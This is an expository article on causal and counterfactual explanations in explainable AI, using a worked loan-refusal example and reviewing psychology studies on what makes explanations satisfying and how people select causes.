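# Causal and counterfactual explanations in explainable AI, and what people find satisfying

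## What is being explained, to whom, and what does "post hoc" mean?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops and tests ways to account for the outputs of machine-learning models in terms people can understand. A machine-learning model is a program that engineers fit to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Fitting a large model sets millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell how they combine to produce an output just by reading them. Older systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, used if-then rules written by people, so it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Banks, hospitals and courts now use models without such rules, but the people affected by the outputs still want them explained.

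People explain a crash or a failed exam by naming a cause or by saying what would have had to be different to prevent it. XAI has adopted both kinds of explanation.

### A refused loan

Take a lender whose model reads three numbers from each application, all in thousands: income, savings and debt. The model approves the loan if

2 × income + 3 × savings − 4 × debt ≥ 60.

An applicant with an income of 40, savings of 5 and a debt of 10 scores 80 + 15 − 40 = 55, and the model rejects her application.

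The explanations here concern why the model produced its output, not why borrowers default. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that models of this kind learn associations, which need not reflect causes. "Debt lowered her score" is therefore true of this model whether or not debt causes borrowers to default. Explaining the refusal also differs from showing that it was a good decision. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of social science research on explanation, uses "justification" only for an argument that a decision is good, which may leave out how the decision was made.

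"Why did you refuse me?" can also have several correct answers, because a why-question usually has a contrast case, the alternative outcome that the asker has in mind. Suppose the applicant wants to know why she was refused when a neighbour with the same income and savings but a debt of 8 got a loan, with a score of 63. The answer is her debt. If she compares herself with a cousin who has the same savings and debt but got a loan with an income of 45 and a score of 65, the answer is her income. If she herself got a loan last year, when her savings were 8 and her score was 64, and she wants to know what changed, the answer is the fall in her savings. All three answers correctly explain the same refusal by the same formula. Most of the researchers in Miller's survey hold that every why-question has a contrast case, stated or not. A minority exempts questions that people ask purely out of curiosity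 about how a fact fits into the world.

For the simplest contrast case, approval, here is one explanation of each form:

- Causal: "We refused the loan because you owe 10,000."
- Counterfactual: "If you had owed 8,750, we would have approved the loan."

A causal explanation has the form "A happened because of B" and cites an actual fact as a cause. A counterfactual explanation has the form "if B had been different, A would not have happened". The contrast case (approval) is a different outcome, while the counterfactual condition (a debt of 8,750) is a different circumstance that would have led to that outcome. Authors use the word "counterfactual" for both, which causes some confusion.

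The two sentences about the loan cite the same feature, and psychologists who compare causal and counterfactual explanations deliberately match them in this way. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) used matched pairs about a drink-driving app: a man was under the limit "because he drank on a full stomach", or would have been over it "if he had drunk on an empty stomach". According to the theory behind the study, people who hear the causal version at first picture only what happened. The counterfactual makes them picture both what happened and the imagined alternative, so it carries more information and takes more effort. The loan counterfactual also includes a number, which the causal version lacks, but many other numbers would have brought approval too, such as an income of 42,500 or savings of about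 6,670.

"Causal explanation" has this everyday sense throughout the psychological literature. Celar and Byrne note that machine-learning researchers often reserve the term for cases where they have a causal model, such as a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that state what determines each variable.

Much of the interest in counterfactual explanations comes from the hope of recourse, an action a person could take to get a better decision. The stock example is a refused bank loan, as Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) observe in *Features of Explainability*. But a true counterfactual can be poor advice. Suppose the applicant uses her savings to pay off 1,250 of her debt. Her debt is now 8.75, as the explanation specified, but her savings have dropped to 3.75, her score is 80 + 11.25 − 35 = 56.25, and the model refuses her again. She would have to spend all 5,000 of her savings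 on the debt to reach 60. The explanation described an intervention, in which someone sets a variable to a value from outside, here with income and savings held fixed. Paying from savings changed both her debt and her savings.

### Who asks

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that nobody should call a system interpretable without saying for whom, and they work through a loan application much like this one. The applicant wants to know what to change, or on what grounds she can contest the refusal. The clerk who enters her details and passes on the result needs to know that the inputs were right and has to answer her questions. Senior staff, who set the policy that turns scores into decisions, want those decisions to be good. Developers want to find out where the model goes wrong so they can improve it. A regulator or ombudsman checks past outputs against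 the rules. The example also includes earlier borrowers, whose records went into the model and who may never learn that it exists.

These people ask different questions. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists the kinds of question that lead users to seek an explanation, including "Why didn't it do z?", "What would it have done if x were different?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?" The applicant is asking the first of these, and "if you had owed 8,750" answers it. That answer is of little use to an auditor who suspects discrimination, because the auditor needs to know how the model treats whole groups of applicants, and a developer would rather have the three weights.

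Their interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues mention the lender's worry that applicants who understand the model will game it. Lipton describes how borrowers can already do this in credit scoring. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which raises her rating without changing her ability to repay. Giving every applicant a full explanation may therefore make the model's predictions worse.

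### Where explanations come from

The most direct source of explanation is a model simple enough to read, like the lender's one-line formula, which the applicant can use to check the refusal herself. Under Lipton's strict definition, a person must be able to take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. The type of model does not guarantee this, since a linear formula with thousands of terms fails the test. Lipton thinks such a formula may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a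 claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that assigns weights to words. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a large neural network that makes the same decisions. An analyst can no longer read how a decision is made, but can still probe the network from outside with a post-hoc method. One of the best known is LIME, which Hase and Bansal (2020) describe and test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. LIME generates many variants of the application, records the network's output for each, and fits a small linear formula to the results. This produces a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. If the network outputs its scores, LIME should recover weights close to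 2, 3 and −4. Another kind of post-hoc method searches the variants for one that turns the refusal into an approval, and presents the difference as a counterfactual explanation.

The category goes back to Lipton's paper, which divided the field's techniques into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Post-hoc methods included explanations in words, visualisations, explanations by similar cases, and local approximations such as LIME. Lipton compared them to the way people explain their own decisions. Nobody can inspect the mechanism by which a person decides, yet people explain their decisions all the time, and the process that produces the explanation may be distinct from the one that produced the decision. Post-hoc explanation appealed to engineers because they could keep an opaque and accurate model and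 explain it afterwards. Lipton also warned that anyone who tunes explanations to please their audience may end up with misleading but plausible ones, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" to justify discriminatory choices. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) still describes the field as split between an intrinsic and a post-hoc camp, and credits the split to him.

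"Post hoc" is Latin for "after this", but timing alone doesn't make an explanation post hoc. A post-hoc explanation is produced after a decision by a process other than the one that made the decision, and that separate process creates the risk. Researchers who trace a network's computation also work after the decision. They might look for an internal quantity that tracks the applicant's debt, alter it, and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. An account that cites the parts and steps of the model's own computation is a model-internal explanation. Mechanistic interpretability, the research programme that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, aims at explanations of this kind. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) judge in *From Plausible to Actionable* that only people with advanced expertise can use them. Lipton himself warned that his division was not absolute, and this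 kind of analysis has features of both sides.

The remaining, newer source is the self-explanation, a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output. If the lender gives the application to a large language model, the model can refuse the loan and then, on request, write "the debt is too high for this income". Self-explanations are hard to classify because one network produces both the decision and the account, whereas the text explanations Lipton had in mind came from a second model trained to imitate human explanations. Whether the process behind the account has any access to the process behind the decision is an empirical question, and Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that it does.

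Explanations with the same form can come from different sources. An applicant who reads "Because you owe 10,000" cannot tell whether it came from the formula, from LIME, from an analysis of the network's internals or from a chatbot.

### How to judge an explanation

Suppose the model does not use employment history, but the lender's letter says, "We refused the loan because you have been in your job for less than a year." Many applicants would accept that, since lenders do care about steady work. The explanation has high plausibility, meaning that people find it convincing, but no faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing the two, and say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to predict reoffending.

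Plausibility depends on the audience. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, a medical explanation full of technical terms may persuade a patient, while a doctor spots the faulty reasoning. Faithfulness does not vary with the audience, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure it, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. One common check of faithfulness is to remove whatever is listed as important in the explanation and see whether the output changes. For the loan applicant, deleting her employment history leaves her score at 55, while setting her debt to zero raises it to 95. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out.

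Explanatory satisfaction is a person's positive feeling that an explanation has answered their question, or their rating of how well it did so. Hoffman and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure it, which asks users whether an explanation seems complete, has enough detail and is useful to their goals. In a trial with eight volunteers, good explanations of everyday technology scored 42.75 on average and deliberately bad ones scored 30.00. The ratings therefore followed quality to some extent, although the sample was small and the bad explanations were very bad. How satisfying an explanation is can easily differ from how faithful it is. For example, "Your score was 2 × 40 + 3 × 5 − 4 × 10 = 55, and the threshold is 60" is completely faithful, but an applicant who wanted to know what to do next may well find it useless.

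A prediction test measures how well people understand a system by having them predict its outputs on new cases after seeing explanations. Hase and Bansal ran two versions. In forward simulation, people study a set of cases with explanations and then predict the outputs for new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case with its output and explanation, and predict the output for an edited version of that case. Both versions need a baseline, because people who know something about lending will often guess right without an explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor P first answers from (x, y, x′) and then from (x, y, e, x′), where x is the original case, y the model's output, x′ the edited case and e the explanation. Any gain in accuracy counts as the effect of e.

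If the refused applicant's income rose to 60 and her debt to 15, someone who had read only "because you owe 10,000" would probably predict another refusal, since the debt has gone up. But the score would be 120 + 15 − 60 = 75, and the model would approve her. The causal explanation was plausible, and faithful as far as it went, but it failed the prediction test. The false explanation about employment could do better on ordinary cases. If this lender's applicants with long service tend to have high incomes and small debts, a reader who believes that the model rewards long service will predict most of its decisions correctly.

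Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 trained undergraduates and collected more than 2,100 responses. Only a few combinations of method and task clearly improved the students' predictions of a model's output. The students' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped in counterfactual simulation, which is predicting the model's output after the input changes. With so few students, the margins of error reached about ten percentage points, so the study could have missed modest benefits.

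## What makes an explanation satisfying?

Psychologists and philosophers had studied everyday explanation for decades before engineers needed to explain neural networks. Miller surveyed more than 250 of their publications because he thought XAI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He concluded that explanations are contrastive, selective and social, and that causes matter more in them than probabilities. Much of the evidence for these conclusions concerns how people give explanations, and less of it concerns how people feel about the ones they receive.

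### Miller's four conclusions

A contrastive explanation cites what makes the difference between the actual outcome and the contrast case. Philosophers argue for contrast mostly from examples. For instance, "because she was hot" does not explain why Elizabeth opened the door instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. There is also some experimental support. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. The describers listed more features, while the explainers concentrated on those that set the category apart. Miller also cites user studies of software that responds to its surroundings, in which people often asked "Why not…?" He infers that people will be happier with contrastive answers because they seem to think in contrasts already, but neither result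 shows that they are.

Explanations need to be selective partly because events have so many causes. Hilton drew the causal chain for a story about a fatal car crash that was only a few paragraphs long. The chain had more than 20 events and 30 causes, of which people mention only a few. Irrelevant information can also distort people's judgments. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student studied for 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. When the experimenters added irrelevant facts about him, participants predicted better grades for the 3-hour student and worse grades for the 31-hour one. The effect disappeared in a later experiment, in which participants learned that the experimenters had picked the facts at random. People had apparently assumed that anything they were told was relevant.

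Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct and how complete a music recommender's explanations were. People understood the system best when the explanations were both correct and complete, although these took more effort to read. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. Leaving out information therefore helps only if people don't feel that it is missing.

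Explanations are social because explainers fit them to their listeners. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. Participants explained the assault to someone who already knew about George's character, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to choose causes the listener did not know. But the listener was a researcher playing a part, so the experiment could not test whether real listeners find tailored explanations more satisfying.

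Miller's remaining conclusion, that "probabilities probably don't matter", combines two claims. One is that people dislike explanations that cite statistics. He supports this mostly with examples, which are persuasive but are not experiments. In one, a student asks why she got 50% in an exam and is told that most students got about 50%. The refused loan applicant would get the same kind of answer if the lender told her, "We refuse most people who owe 10,000."

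The other claim, that people do not always prefer the most probable explanation, has better support. McClure found that people judge explanations more by their usefulness and relevance than by their probability. When Leddo and colleagues asked why Fred went to a restaurant, participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "Fred was hungry", although two facts together can never be more probable than one of them alone. The participants did consider probability, but they seem to have mistaken a fuller explanation for a more probable one.

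### Does satisfaction follow learning?

People might like some explanations more than others because they learn more from them. *Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) tested this idea in five studies and compared two accounts of what satisfaction does. On the "aligned motivation" account, an explanation satisfies people to the extent that they learn something new and useful about their question from it. On the "brute motivation" account, satisfaction rewards people for seeking explanations, so they keep asking and learn more in the long run, but the explanations they like best need not be the ones they learn most from. Liquin and Lombrozo compare this to appetite. People might crave the foods they most need, or cravings might just make them eat, which will nourish them if the available food is good enough.

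In Study 1, 184 adults each read four answers from a children's fact book, to questions such as "Why do some stars explode?" They rated each answer on seven-point scales for satisfaction and seven other qualities. The best predictor of satisfaction was whether people thought there was something to learn from the answer. Its standardised coefficient was 0.31, meaning that a rating one standard deviation higher went with a satisfaction rating 0.31 standard deviations higher, with the other ratings held fixed. Four other ratings predicted satisfaction: whether the answer revealed a general pattern (0.15), how much it had taught the reader (0.13), how useful it would be in future (0.12) and whether it seemed to require special expertise (0.09).

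These are all people's own judgements, which may not match what they actually learned. In Study 2, 396 adults each read one textbook explanation and then took a multiple-choice test on it. Satisfaction again rose with how much people thought they had learned (0.31) and how useful they expected it to be (0.33). But their test scores had no detectable relation to satisfaction (−0.04) or to how much they thought they had learned. The test was crude, with only four questions, two of them about irrelevant details. Nobody took it before reading, so some scores reflected what people already knew.

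Liquin and Lombrozo therefore tried a more demanding measure in Study 3, in which 320 adults wrote out textbook explanations from memory and a program compared their wording with the original. Closer recall went with slightly higher satisfaction (0.12), but multiple-choice scores again showed no detectable relation to satisfaction.

Textbook explanations are all fairly good, which could hide a stronger link between recall and satisfaction. In Study 4, Liquin and Lombrozo gave 525 adults both good and bad explanations, such as circular ones, for findings in physics and psychology. Some versions also included details about smaller parts of the thing being explained, such as brain regions in an explanation of a lapse of attention. Experts had checked that these details explained nothing further. Satisfaction was 0.46 standard deviations higher for the good explanations than for the bad ones,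 and the irrelevant details raised it by another 0.10 without improving recall. Recall weakly predicted satisfaction with the good explanations (0.08) but did not detectably predict satisfaction with the bad ones.

The irrelevant details also made people think they had learned more about the question. When Liquin and Lombrozo controlled for this belief, the details no longer affected satisfaction. People seem to have liked the details because they mistook them for part of the answer. But this analysis assumes that perceived learning affects satisfaction and not the other way round.

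Study 5 tested that assumption. Its 204 participants took a fake assessment that supposedly predicted which explanations would suit them. For one group, the experimenters labelled explanations "high learning" or "low learning" at random. People thought they had learned more from those labelled "high", and found them more satisfying by 0.24 standard deviations. The labels did not change their answers to an unrelated question, whether the explanation reminded them of a film or television show, so people were not just giving higher ratings throughout. For the other group, the labels supposedly predicted satisfaction, and people reported 0.29 standard deviations more learning from the explanations they expected to like. Perceived learning and satisfaction therefore influence each other, which weakens the analysis in Study 4.

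Neither account fits all of these results. Brute motivation doesn't explain why satisfaction follows perceived learning so closely. It also doesn't predict another result from Study 2, that people who were more satisfied with an answer were more curious about related questions (0.32) than about unrelated ones (0.17). But if satisfaction were well aligned with learning, it should have predicted test scores, and satisfied readers should have lost more interest in the original question than other readers did. Neither happened. Liquin and Lombrozo settle on "imperfectly aligned motivation", in which satisfaction guides people towards explanations they believe they are learning from, although they are often wrong about that.

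The results fit the aligned account better for perceived learning than for actual learning. But the tests of actual learning measured what people remembered a few minutes later. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that a better test would have people use an explanation to make predictions or draw new inferences. A prediction test does this for explanations of a model.

Being selective about explanations may help people learn even if satisfaction is a poor guide to any single explanation. Someone who finds an answer unsatisfying has a reason to keep looking. Children, for example, are more likely to repeat a question when an adult's reply doesn't explain anything, and they ask for more information after a circular answer than after one that describes a mechanism. Liquin and Lombrozo speculate that learners who always chose the most promising explanation might miss subjects that become rewarding only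 after long study. Relying on satisfaction is also risky because a source of false information can exploit people's feeling that they have learned something.

### Simple explanations and complex ones

Philosophers have recommended simple explanations since Aristotle, and early experiments suggested that most people prefer them too. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who was tired, nauseous and gaining weight. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had both mononucleosis and a stomach virus. Pregnancy is simpler because it is one cause instead of three, but it may also have seemed more probable. If each of the four conditions independently affected one woman in ten, one in ten would be pregnant, but only one in a thousand would have all three of the others.

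Lombrozo raised this objection and tested it in experiments published in 2007. *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?* (Lim, 2018) describes the task. An alien has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Participants chose between Tritchet's syndrome alone and the other two diseases together, either of which would explain both symptoms.

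Participants kept choosing the one-disease explanation even when the two-disease explanation was more probable, and switched only when the latter was at least ten times more probable. For example, suppose that Tritchet's syndrome affects one alien in 1,000, and that Morad's disease and Humel infections each affect one in ten, independently. One alien in 100 then has both Morad's and Humel, which makes the pair ten times as common as Tritchet's. In a further experiment, Lombrozo told participants the probability of having both diseases, and the preference for one disease weakened. Some of the preference may therefore have come from difficulty calculating that probability.

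People favour simplicity less when they rate real explanations. In a 2017 study, Zemla and colleagues had people judge the quality of explanations from an online forum. Liquin and Lombrozo report in *Inquiry, Theory-Formation, and the Phenomenology of Explanation* that people favoured explanations that involved several causal mechanisms. Liquin and Lombrozo found the same tendency when 159 adults rated answers from the children's fact book. Answers rated one standard deviation simpler were 0.23 standard deviations less satisfying, and their length did not account for this.

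"Simple" means different things in these experiments, though. In the alien experiments, it means citing fewer causes for the same symptoms. People who call an answer in a fact book simple may just mean it contains little. Liquin and Lombrozo's later studies fit this. With perceived learning and the other ratings held fixed, simplicity made no detectable difference to satisfaction in Study 1 (0.02), and simpler explanations were slightly more satisfying in Study 2 (0.15). People seem to prefer fewer causes as long as they don't feel they are learning less.

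Lim and Daniel Oppenheimer offer a different way to reconcile the results. Their complexity-matching hypothesis is that people expect an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. On this view, an alien with two symptoms is a simple event, so one disease is enough to explain it. They tested the hypothesis by having people predict how complex a satisfying explanation would be, write explanations themselves and evaluate explanations by others. They also reanalysed data from earlier research and used data from Amazon.com, and report support for the hypothesis throughout. If it holds for software, a loan applicant who thinks lending is complicated may find "because you owe 10,000" too simple, even though the lender's formula has only three terms.

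Breadth has a smaller effect. Pregnancy was a broad explanation because it covered all of Cheryl's symptoms, but Liquin and Lombrozo asked about another kind of breadth, whether an explanation applies to other cases. Broader answers in this sense were a little more satisfying in their earlier paper (0.13), but in the 2022 studies breadth added almost nothing once the other ratings were held fixed (0.01 and 0.02). Satisfaction still depended on whether an answer revealed a genuine pattern. For the loan applicant, "we subtract four points for every thousand you owe" states such a pattern, while "because you owe 10,000" leaves her to guess it.

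Many people also like an explanation to include a mechanism, an account of how the cause brings about the effect. The irrelevant brain details in Study 4 suggest that the appearance of a mechanism is sometimes enough to satisfy them. A label can have a similar effect. Liquin and Lombrozo cite experiments by Giffin and colleagues in which people preferred the explanation that Randy imitates others because he "has Depathapy", a tendency to imitate others, to the explanation that he has the tendency. The invented name adds no information, but people take it as a sign that somebody has identified a cause. A lender who blames a refusal on "elevated affordability risk" may benefit from the same assumption.

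Which of these qualities matters most depends on what people want to do with the explanation. Vasilyeva and colleagues gave participants different tasks, such as working out what causes a trait in an organism, sorting organisms into groups, or saying what a trait is for. Miller reports that participants gave higher ratings to the kind of explanation that suited their task. An auditor and an applicant could therefore rate the same explanation of a model differently without either being mistaken.

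### Rating explanations of AI systems

Most of these experiments were about stars, illnesses and other people, but XAI researchers have to ask about software. Hoffman and colleagues built their questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, to do this. It covers completeness, detail and usefulness, among other things.

Liquin and Lombrozo measured satisfaction with a single question, "How satisfying do you find the answer to this question?", and asked about usefulness separately, so they could test whether the two were related. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale includes usefulness in its score, so a researcher learns little from finding that useful explanations score higher on it. Two explanations can also earn the same total for different reasons, which a researcher who reports only the total would miss. The refused applicant might rate the lender's full calculation high for detail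 and completeness but low for usefulness, and do the reverse for "if you had owed 8,750, we would have approved the loan".

Ratings can identify explanations that fail badly. The eight volunteers in the trial by Hoffman and colleagues scored deliberately bad explanations well below good ones, and the 525 participants in Study 4 did the same with circular ones. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because users who rate one design slightly above another may have learned more from it or may only feel that they did. The randomly assigned labels in Study 5 shifted satisfaction by about a quarter of a standard deviation without any change to the explanations. A company that introduces its explanations as "designed to help you understand" might therefore raise its ratings as much as it would by using a better method.

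A further problem with the question about completeness is that users can judge only what they see. Liquin and Lombrozo point out that explanations are rarely complete, since someone who says that the water spilled because the dog bumped the table could always add why the dog was running. Listeners can often guess what an everyday explanation leaves out, but the loan applicant does not know which features the model uses, so she cannot tell whether "because you owe 10,000" omits one minor factor or fifty important ones. For the same reason, she could rate a false explanation as complete, detailed and useful.

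A satisfaction rating is still the right measure of whether users feel a system has answered their question. A company may reasonably want to know this, since dissatisfied applicants will complain or ask again.

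## How do people choose which cause to mention?

A forest fire needs a spark, dry wood and oxygen, yet people who know this still say that the lightning caused the fire. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, call this choice "causal selection". Formal definitions of cause deal with the separate question of what counts as a cause at all. Oxygen influenced the fire, unlike the colour of the trees, but people hardly ever mention it.

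The refused loan raises the same problem. The applicant's income of 40, savings of 5 and debt of 10 together produced her score of 55, but "because you owe 10,000" cites only the debt. A program that writes short explanations has to leave out some causes, and it may puzzle or mislead readers if it doesn't choose which to mention the way people do.

### What the contrast case rules out

The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed the difference condition in 1990. Under this rule, the answer to "Why P rather than Q?" should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which builds a formal model on this rule, gives the example of a program that classifies a picture as a crow. If someone asks why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie", the answer is the colour, since a magpie is partly white. The beak and feathers don't answer the question because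 magpies have them too. Under the same rule, debt is the answer when the applicant compares herself with her neighbour, since they differ in nothing else.

The philosopher David Lewis had suggested a similar rule in 1986. His example was that he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University had invited him, an event that would presumably not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. Lewis's rule requires people to imagine how Q would have come about, whereas Lipton's compares P with what actually happened, so it also covers questions about two real cases, such as why one leaf is yellow while another is blue.

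Temple disputed the importance of contrast in 1988, arguing that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that the second question requires a much fuller answer. A full answer about a barn that burned down would include every cause of the fire, even oxygen, and would also have to explain why other barns don't usually burn, which is more than people who ask about the barn want to know.

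The difference condition removes the causes two cases share, but it doesn't choose among those that remain. If the neighbour also earned more than the applicant, income and debt would both qualify. The condition also needs a contrast case, but people often ask "Why did the barn catch fire?" without giving one. Hesslow suggested in the 1980s that they then have ordinary barns in mind. Ordinary barns contain oxygen and dry hay and have no sprinklers, so the explanation is the lit cigarette someone dropped.

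### Unusual and forbidden causes

According to Hesslow, which cause people choose depends on what is normal. The psychologists Hilton and Slugoski gave abnormal conditions a similar role in 1986. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, illustrate the idea by reversing the usual facts about fire. If people struck matches all the time, but fires started only on the rare occasions when oxygen was present, the oxygen would seem to be the cause.

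Norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986, helps explain why unusual events stand out. Which alternatives to an event come to mind easily depends partly on what people consider normal. If a driver took an unfamiliar route, for example, people readily imagine him taking his usual one, but they are less likely to imagine the reverse. So when people look for a change that would have prevented an outcome, they are likely to think first of changing the unusual event.

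The best explanation of a refusal can therefore depend on who else applies, even if the lender's formula and the applicant stay the same. Suppose most applicants with an income of 40 have savings of 5 and a debt of 8, which gives them a score of 63. The refused applicant is then unusual in her debt. If most of them instead have savings of 8 and a debt of 10, they score 64, and her savings are what is unusual.

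Norms also include rules about what people should do. In one experiment, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and later she has no pen to write down an important message. If the department allowed only assistants to take pens, participants tended to say the professor caused the problem. They were much less likely to say so if professors were allowed to take pens too. In a variant by Roxborough and Cumby, professors always took pens and assistants never did, although only assistants were allowed to. Participants still tended to pick the professor, whose action was common but forbidden.

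Kominsky and colleagues found an effect of normality in a game of chance, where nobody is at fault. This suggests that results like these don't only reflect a desire to blame rule-breakers, or people hearing "Who caused it?" as "Whose fault was it?" In the game, Alex wins if his coin lands heads and his two dice total more than a certain number. The coin lands heads, he rolls a 12, and he wins. Participants were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11 on the dice, which is unlikely, than when he needed more than 2, although the coin was equally necessary in both versions. The difference disappeared when either the coin or the dice would have been enough to win.

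### Correlation across imagined alternatives

Quillien and Lucas assume that people choose a cause in two steps. People first imagine other ways the situation could have gone, favouring those that are likely and close to what actually happened. They then rate each cause by how much changing it would change the outcome, on average, across these alternatives. If nothing else influences both the cause and the outcome, this rating is the correlation between the two.

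Alice plays a game in which she draws one ball from each of two boxes and needs both to be coloured to win. In box A, nine out of ten balls are coloured, and in box B, one out of ten is. Both of the balls she draws are coloured. Which draw made her win?

As a first approximation, imagine 100 rounds that follow the odds. Alice draws a coloured ball from both boxes in 9 rounds, only from A in 81, only from B in 1 and from neither in 9. She therefore wins 9 rounds. She draws a coloured ball from A in 90 rounds and loses most of them, but she draws one from B in only 10 rounds and wins 9 of those. The correlation between an event C and winning is

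[P(C and win) − P(C) × P(win)] ÷ √[P(C) × (1 − P(C)) × P(win) × (1 − P(win))].

For A this is (0.09 − 0.081) ÷ (0.3 × 0.286), or about 0.10. For B it is (0.09 − 0.009) ÷ (0.3 × 0.286), or about 0.94. People should say that she won because of the draw from B, the rare event.

If one coloured ball is enough to win, Alice wins 91 of 100 rounds and loses only the 9 in which both balls are black. She loses 9 of the 10 rounds in which she draws a black ball from A, but only 9 of the 90 in which she draws one from B. The correlations with winning swap, to 0.94 for a coloured ball from A and 0.10 for one from B, so people should name the more common event, the coloured ball from A.

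Icard and colleagues had already predicted and found this reversal. They took stories from earlier experiments, such as one in which Billy and Suzy set off a motion detector, and varied whether one of the two events broke a norm. When the outcome needed both events, participants rated that event as more of a cause if it broke a norm than if it didn't. When either event was enough, they rated it as less of a cause if it broke a norm. The reversal held for broken rules and for statistically unusual events. A wish to blame rule-breakers does not easily explain it, since that wish should raise the rule-breaker's rating in both kinds of story.

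Their own explanation also has people imagine alternatives, but in a different way. Sometimes people imagine that the cause C did not happen and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred, which tests whether C was necessary. At other times they imagine that C did happen and ask whether it would have been enough under somewhat different conditions, which tests whether it was sufficient. They imagine C more often the more normal it is, so its rating is

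(1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

If the outcome needs both causes, the necessity of C is 1 and its sufficiency is the probability of the other cause. If either cause is enough, the necessity of C is 0 and its sufficiency is 1. Alice's draw from B therefore scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 when she needs both.

The 100 rounds above ignored what actually happened to Alice. In the full account by Quillien and Lucas, people copy each event from the real round with probability s, and otherwise imagine it according to its odds:

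probability of imagining x = s × (1 if x happened, otherwise 0) + (1 − s) × P(x).

The value of s that best fitted their experiments was 0.73. People would then imagine a coloured ball from box B in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 76%, of the alternatives. This changes the ratings but not their order:

| Account | Both needed: A | Both needed: B | Either enough: A | Either enough: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
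| Correlation, s = 0 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Correlation, s = 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Icard and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The accounts differ on whether a cause's rating in these two-cause games depends on how likely the other cause was when either is enough. In the formula of Icard and colleagues it doesn't, which fits what Kominsky and colleagues found with the coin and dice. On the correlation account, a cause should get a higher rating if the other was unlikely, and Morris and colleagues found this in a later experiment.

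Quillien and Lucas designed more complicated games in which the two accounts make different predictions. In the first, a player drew from four urns and needed three coloured balls to win. Two urns gave a coloured ball one time in ten, and the other two nine times in ten. The player drew four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary. The necessity-and-sufficiency account predicts higher ratings for the common draws. The correlation account predicts higher ratings for the rare ones, because a player in this game usually gets the two common balls and needs at least one rare one to win. The 37 participants rated the rare draws higher, at 6.45 against 5.35 on a nine-point scale.

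A simple preference for rare causes can't explain the results of the next game. The player drew from three urns, with 5%, 50% and 95% chances of a coloured ball, and needed at least two coloured balls to win. When he drew three, participants rated the 50% urn highest (6.52, against 5.52 for the 5% urn and 5.12 for the 95% urn). In many of the imagined alternatives, the player misses the 5% ball and gets the 95% one, so the 50% urn decides the game. Another group, who saw a player draw black from the 95% urn and coloured balls from the other two, rated the 5% urn above the 50% urn (7.65 against 6.36). The urns and rules were the same, so participants must have taken account of what happened in the round they saw.

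In a third game, however, the necessity-and-sufficiency account fit the average ratings better than the correlation account did (a correlation of 0.98, against 0.80), though both ranked the causes correctly within each version of the game. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested a newer model, which also specifies the mental steps involved, in a more realistic situation with both immediate and more distant causes. The new model did as well as the leading ones, but all of them fell short in some respect.

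In all the urn games, participants also knew the rules and had played ten rounds. A loan applicant doesn't know the lender's formula or what other applicants owe, so she cannot work out which cause an informed person would choose and has to rely on the one the explanation gives.

### "Because" and "if only"

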